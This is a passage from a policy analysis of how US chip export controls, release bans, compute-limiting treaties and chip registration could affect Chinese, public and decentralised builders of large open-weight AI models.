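The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Foreign factories now have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls, so Huawei and its rivals will have to rely more on factories in China.

Licensed H200s could solve the problem faster. About 6,500 would be enough for a run like the largest of 2026, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100. But Singh writes that Nvidia has lost access to the Chinese market, which suggests few licensed chips are arriving. Beijing is partly responsible. In 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips, required state-funded data centres to use domestic ones, and banned ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. China could relax these rules if its developers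 ran short, but importing H200s would reduce Huawei's sales.

Better methods can also make up for having fewer chips. Another 2.5-fold gain, like the one Moonshot claims for K3, would more than offset the loss of half the company's computing power. But the experiments behind such gains also need chips, and developers with more chips can copy the published methods and regain their lead.

A shortage of computing power gives Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights, because they have more chips left for training when foreign hosting firms serve some of the customers.

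The rule seems likely to delay the next large models from Moonshot and Z.ai by several months, perhaps a year. DeepSeek's delay should be shorter if the Huawei chips work as planned. The length of these delays depends heavily on licensing and enforcement, and politics could change both. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that the rule violates understandings between the two countries, which gives Beijing a reason to demand changes to the rule in trade talks.

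### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of getting round US chip controls. He alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips and used similar ones in Thailand. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that the chips were "potentially" for training, so the accusation did not establish what Moonshot had used them for. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

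Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for this and kept switching how it accessed the model to avoid detection. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude models. Moonshot did not respond publicly at the time.

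Some experts doubted that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, because Anthropic released it only about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. A US export order also restricted foreign access to Fable for part of that time. A model of K3's size needs months of pre-training, so Moonshot must have started before Fable came out. But a few weeks would be long enough to collect Fable's answers for the last stage of post-training, and Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models before that. The timing therefore weakens the claim that most of K3's ability came from Fable, but it doesn't rule out distillation.

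The day before Kratsios spoke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions and the Entity List for foreign companies that stole intellectual property. A company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, needs a licence to buy US technology, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. A listing would cut Moonshot off from US chips more firmly than the November rule, under which BIS considers each application on its merits.

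The US administration had previously delayed listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing, although a panel of several government departments had approved the listing in June, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After Bessent's warning, there were no new listings for four months. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the Commerce Department had last added companies in October 2025.

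On 23 November the department finally listed seven companies, but not Moonshot. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the seven included Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba called its unit's listing a mistake.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that the US blacklisting of Megaspeed would have little effect because it didn't cover foreign-made goods, and a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's chips. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the blacklisting could still stop Chinese developers from renting Megaspeed's future chips, even though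 none of those developers has been blacklisted for its models.

### Public projects

Public builders in Europe, South Korea and India can still buy chips much as before. Those in countries newly covered by the licensing rules need permission to buy any advanced chips, because the 12 million TPP threshold applies only to computing power for companies from China and the other listed countries. AI Singapore, for example, would need a licence for a single server of H200s. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), BIS will also consider how well each country enforces export controls, so smuggling by others could delay a research institute's licence.

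Such an institute can still rent computing power from the local data centres of an American cloud company, which doesn't need the country licence. That would be enough to train a model, but some governments fund their own models partly to depend less on foreign companies, and renting from one would undermine that aim.

The UAE matters most for the public route because K2-Horizon, the largest fully open model, comes from a university there. Training it took about as much compute as 758 H100s could supply in 90 days. A successor ten times that size would need thousands of recent chips, and the university's access to them would depend on whether the US had approved the parties involved. The university could also rent computing power abroad, as the developer of Falcon 180B did.

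Holland & Knight explain that the BIS rule also restricts access for non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A public project that publishes its weights makes them available to every Chinese company, so the rule could affect public builders everywhere. BIS probably didn't mean to include open releases, since US export rules generally don't apply to published technology. But computing centres that host large open projects have good reason to ask BIS to confirm that open releases are excluded before the comment period ends.

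### Decentralised networks

The networks that have trained models over the internet so far are below the threshold. Covenant-72B had an average of 24.4 active peers with eight B200s each. Their combined TPP was:

24.4 × 8 × 36,000 ≈ 7 million

Even if a Chinese company had organised the run and all the chips had been in foreign data centres, the run would have used less than 60% of the limit. But a network large enough to match the biggest Chinese runs would need about 580 such peers, with a combined TPP of 167 million, or 14 times the limit.

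Whether the rule applied would then depend on who received the computing power. A contributor in China who lends chips to a foreign project provides computing power, while a Chinese company that organises a run on other people's machines receives it. 0G Labs says it trained a model with China Mobile, and a much larger joint project could need licences if it used foreign data centres. The rule also applies when the customer uses the access to train models for companies in the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

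Anonymity could cause problems even for networks with no Chinese organiser. Many of Covenant's contributors probably rented their machines. Under the new rule, data centres would have to know who owned or controlled their customers, and they might also ask who the model was for. A network that pays pseudonymous contributors through a blockchain may not be able to answer, and a cautious data centre could refuse to host them. Volunteers with gaming cards at home, like most of those in Pluralis's Agora run, don't have this problem because they own their hardware.

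Chinese companies could also use decentralised training to get round the limit. In theory, Moonshot could rent just under 758 H100s from each of several unrelated data centres and exchange updates between them only occasionally. Nine sites could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI expects such runs to be less efficient, so Moonshot would need about 13 sites to match what a single cluster could achieve with that much computation.

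BIS could argue that the shared training run made these sites "linked data centers", since digital links are enough. But each operator would see only a customer below the limit, and might not know about the other 12. Enforcement would depend on whether the operators or BIS could recognise that work in different countries was part of the same training run.

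## If governments went further, which route could still build large open models?

Companies would still build the largest open models under most stricter rules, though perhaps in different countries. If the US and China both banned the release of very large models, Mistral, in France, would probably publish the largest new ones. A treaty that limited training almost everywhere would close all three routes to very large models. Decentralised networks are unlikely to take the lead in either case, because stopping companies would not give the networks more chips.

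### One country bans release

Suppose one government bans publishing the weights of any new model with more than 500 billion total parameters. The ban applies to every developer and hosting website in the country, but training such models stays legal.

The effect of a ban would depend on which country imposed it. A US ban would rule out models like Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it would not affect the record for the largest open model, which Moonshot AI holds. A Chinese ban would stop Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent at once. The largest new open models would then have about 1 trillion parameters, like Mistral Large 4, instead of about 3 trillion.

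China has considered such a ban. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was barring public release. The draft rules of October are much milder. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could cut off its open models but is not doing so now.

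A government can stop a company quickly. In June 2026, the US required export licences for two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An open-weight developer could cancel its next release just as quickly, but it could not take back the models it had already published.

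Authorities could enforce a release ban without monitoring training, because anyone can see when a model appears online. But by then, people have already downloaded it. A US ban could also affect foreign developers. Hugging Face is based in New York and would have to take down their largest models, so they would need to publish them elsewhere.

Most large companies would probably stay where they are and keep their biggest models closed, as Meta and Alibaba already do with their best ones. Reflection AI has more reason to leave because its business depends on openness, but it would have to find chips and investors abroad. A public project cannot move its supercomputer or its funding. A decentralised network can move most easily because its computers are already in several countries. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2025), reported that INTELLECT-2 at one point had 18 contributors in America,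 Australia and northern Europe.

Users can switch to another country's models more easily than builders can move to another country. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. This seems likely, since many users have already switched. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter at about 61% in mid-2026.

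### The US and China both ban release

China and the US could end up with similar bans without any agreement between them. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes how, in July 2026, Beijing was moving to limit how far Chinese open models could spread abroad while Washington was moving to limit their use in the US. Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI that month, so a full Chinese ban would be a sharp change of policy.

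Outside the two countries, Mistral has published a model with 1 trillion parameters, South Korea's SK Telecom one with 688 billion, and the university in Abu Dhabi one with 375 billion. These builders could also start from Kimi K3, since its weights are already public. For several years, the largest open model in use might therefore be an improved version of K3.

Long predicted in 2024 that decentralised training would guarantee access to base models, and Kryś and colleagues think it would matter most if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so. But Apertus took 13 times as much compute to train as the decentralised Covenant-72B, and the upper estimate for Mistral Large 4 is 37 times as much. Even if decentralised runs grew fivefold each year and the other routes did not grow, a network would need about 19 months to match Apertus and more than two years to match the upper estimate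 for Mistral Large 4. A ban might attract more volunteers, but it would also apply to any network whose organiser was in the US or China.

Under the joint ban, the largest open models would therefore be smaller and would come from a company in a third country. How long this lasted would depend on American and Chinese pressure. Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia, so the US could make future deliveries conditional on France adopting the same ban.

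*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US alone paused all AI development, it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. A ban on open releases alone would probably gain less time, since Mistral released Large 4 about three months after K3 and, by Mistral's own figures, Large 4 is better than K3 at coding.

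### A treaty limits training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a serious threat to human survival. They propose a treaty, led by the US and China, that would divide training runs by their compute:

- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
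- Smaller runs would need neither.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 35% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take almost six years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single unmonitored site could not realistically exceed it. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory.

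The limit is far below the open frontier and would rule out new models on the scale of Kimi K3, Llama 3.1 405B, Apertus or K2-Horizon. BLOOM and Covenant-72B fall between the two thresholds, as does Pluralis-8B, which volunteers trained mostly on gaming graphics cards.

The treaty would remove most of the companies' advantage in computing power, since Covenant-72B already used almost half of the maximum it would allow. Companies would still have better data and larger research teams, and they could train with fewer restarts and less waste.

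A limit on compute is not a limit on parameters. A model with the shape of Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, could be trained on 5 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is just within the limit, but K2 was trained on three times as many tokens, so the new model would probably be weaker unless its data or methods were better.

Better methods are the main threat to the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in less than three years a training run at the treaty's limit could produce a model as capable as K3. They therefore want to restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. These restrictions would especially affect fully open projects, because they publish their methods.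 Research on training over slow connections would probably count as making the treaty harder to verify, so decentralised networks could lose the right to improve the technique they depend on.

Decentralised networks would also be subject to inspection. Each of Covenant's peers had at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so it would have to be in a monitored facility. Most of the home computers in Pluralis's Agora run would not have to be, but the run as a whole would still need approval, and a network with no organiser would have nobody to apply for it.

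A softer treaty could license large runs instead of banning them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Owners of AI computers would report to it how the machines were used, and its members would agree on a limit on the size of runs, which they could lower as methods improved. Runs below the limit could still have to meet safety standards. Companies and universities could apply for a licence much more easily than an anonymous network could.

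Both proposals would deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues also propose sanctions and, if necessary, other action to disrupt dangerous projects. Wide membership is essential because the limit is so low that about 400 H100s could exceed it in 90 days, and many countries already have that many. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

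### Chips are registered or carry controls

Governments could instead require owners to register their AI chips, and later require chips that measure or limit their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 such mechanisms and rates how close each is to being usable.

The easiest methods use information that cloud companies already collect for billing, such as the number of chips and hours. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has tested it thoroughly against customers who try to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when training is spread across several providers. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre but can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation. Training BLOOM used an average of about 150 kilowatts, while Mistral's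 cluster draws nearly 70 times as much.

A meter on the chip would be more reliable. It would count operations and could stop the chip when it had used up a licensed allowance. In one design, 10,000 tiny security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. But nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years until enough chips had the meters. If work started in January 2027, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

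Chip controls would affect companies and public projects similarly, since both use large clusters that are easy to register. They would cover only some decentralised training. A register of data-centre chips would include the B200s used to train Covenant-72B but not gaming cards like those used in the Agora run. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

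Registration would help governments enforce a limit on training, though it would not itself make models smaller. An American scheme would give China another reason to use Huawei's chips. Ansari warns that hardware controls will become harder to introduce as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the broader objection that developers can compensate for limits on chips with better algorithms, as DeepSeek has done under export controls. This is good evidence that open development can survive a shortage of chips, but weaker evidence that it could survive a meter able to stop a chip completely.

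### The four measures compared

No government has tried any of these measures in full, so the table's entries are inferences about what would happen if governments adopted each measure as described above and enforced it reasonably well.

| | One country bans release above 500 billion parameters | The US and China both ban it | A treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP | AI chips must be registered and later carry meters |
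|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be ordered to stop? | Developers and hosting sites in that country | Developers and hosting sites in both countries | Developers and data centres in all member states | Chip makers, data centres and registered owners |
| What can authorities see? | The release, once it has happened | The release, once it has happened | Large clusters, but small sites less well | Data-centre chips, but not gaming cards |
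| Does work move abroad? | Some start-ups may leave, and users switch to foreign models | Yes, mainly to Europe, South Korea and the Gulf | Yes, to non-members that can get chips | Yes, towards countries and chips outside the scheme |
| Companies | Those elsewhere continue | Those in third countries lead | Limited to 10²⁴ FLOP | Continue under closer supervision |
| Public projects | Stop large releases at home unless exempted | Become more important in third countries | Limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval | Continue under closer supervision |
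| Decentralised networks | Organisers abroad can continue | Organisers in third countries can continue | Limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval | Continue, partly out of sight |
| Largest new open model | About 3 trillion parameters after a US ban, about 1 trillion after a Chinese one | About 1 trillion parameters | Possibly 1 trillion parameters, but much less capable than K3 | No change unless combined with a limit |

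### Can governments find and stop a network?

Much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can gather enough chips to train a powerful model. Clark warned in April 2025 that decentralised training would change this. He also predicted a decentralised run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December, and Covenant-72B came about three months later. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents the change as an advantage. If developers can divide training into tasks small enough for consumer computers, many small contributors could together train models that now need a large data centre.

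Kryś and colleagues worry that a scattered training run is harder to detect, and that one without a central coordinator is harder to stop, because the remaining computers can reorganise themselves when some drop out. People who work on decentralised AI recognise the lack of an off switch but have no clear solution.

Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that rules based on monitoring large data centres can't control models small enough for a decentralised network to train. Judging by Covenant-72B, that limit is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP today. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 21 times higher, which is out of reach for now, but decentralised runs would get there in two to three years if their compute grew three- to fivefold annually. They can already far exceed the treaty's approval threshold.

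The usual reply is that governments don't have to look for data centres. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study ways to regulate computing power, told Transformer that governments could track the biggest companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies also know which customers rent a lot of computing power, and could share that information with each other through a government programme.

Their reply is convincing for the largest closed models, which only about a dozen companies have the data centres to train. It is weaker for open models, because a few thousand H100s are enough to match the largest Chinese runs, and many more organisations can buy or rent that many. Heim and Pilz were also discussing companies that spread training over several data centres, which would need fibre links too large to hide, whereas volunteers use the ordinary internet.

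But governments have other ways to put pressure on networks. Covenant's peers exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage, and Pluralis approved every machine that joined Agora. Both networks had a named organiser, and an order to the organiser or a supplier could have interrupted either run. Investors would also be reluctant to fund an illegal project.

The Covenant network has survived the loss of its founder, so an order against an organiser might not end a network. But Covenant doesn't seem to have done a larger training run since, so losing an organiser may limit what a network can train.

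Kryś and colleagues also argue that chip controls stay relevant, because decentralised training changes how developers connect chips but does not reduce the number they need. They suggest that export controls could also cover memory speed and the links between chips in the same machine. The evidence so far supports their argument. Bandwidth has become less of an obstacle since INTELLECT-1, but nobody has gathered enough chips for a very large decentralised run.

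Governments could also control how people run a published model, since few people could run K3 outside a data centre. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that networks can divide this work between small contributors too. Governments would then have to control the chips themselves, which would again mean a long wait for reliable meters.

### Are public projects the easiest to stop?

A public project is the easiest kind for a government to stop, because the government pays the staff and owns the supercomputer, and can cancel the project without passing a law. A company could go to court or move abroad, and a decentralised training network might carry on without its organiser.

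For the same reason, a government that wants a public project to continue can exempt it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes countries' growing demand for control over how AI is built and used within their borders. A ban on large foreign models would strengthen that demand, because countries that now adapt Chinese or American models would need another source. Lawmakers have also made exceptions for research, as in the EU's AI Act and New York's 2025 bill.

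An exemption would probably allow a public project to train a large model but not necessarily to publish it. If a government banned releases because it feared misuse, the same model would be no safer if a university released it. A national laboratory might restrict its model to officials and approved researchers, in which case the model would not be open-weight.

A strict treaty would leave less room for national exemptions, since each government would suspect the others of using them for secret projects. It might eventually allow an exemption for a joint international project. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the limits. That project could train the world's largest model, but its members would be unlikely to publish the weights.

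Public projects are therefore the most likely to get an exemption for training, but it would do little for frontier open models unless it also covered releasing them.

### Should governments limit open models?

The main argument for limits is that publishing weights is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers can't recall a model and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. It proposes tiered release rules based on risk. Even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open models, accepts that they carry "real and distinct risks". The argument becomes stronger as models become more capable, because a government that waited for proof of serious harm could not then withdraw the model responsible.

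Open models also have benefits that a ban would remove. The letter argues that they increase competition and let customers control their own data without depending on one supplier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. For example, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to analyse the attack on its systems.

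Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open ones. This is a strong objection to an American ban, but not to a joint ban with China. An article in Lawfare rejects the more general claim that the US can't regulate AI because China won't. China already regulates its developers through compulsory registration of technology exports, which supports the article's position, though registration is much less strict than a ban.

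A second article in Just Security argues that export controls would do little about domestic misuse and would force developers to check who their users are, which is incompatible with open access. It recommends judging models one by one.

Both sides say they want to prevent a few people from gaining too much power. Kryś and colleagues see cheap, collectively owned models as a possible safeguard. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument depends on superintelligence being close enough to justify the monitoring. It gives much less reason to restrict an open model that is many months behind the frontier.

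Governments could regulate open models without banning them. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should protect free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

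A release rule based on tests of dangerous abilities would fit the evidence better than a limit on parameters. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Pro with about a third as many parameters, so a size limit can block the weaker model and allow the stronger one. Tests are slower than counting parameters and easier to dispute, and they can miss some abilities. But they would let companies and public projects publish very large models that passed, and would apply equally to a dangerous small model trained on a decentralised network.
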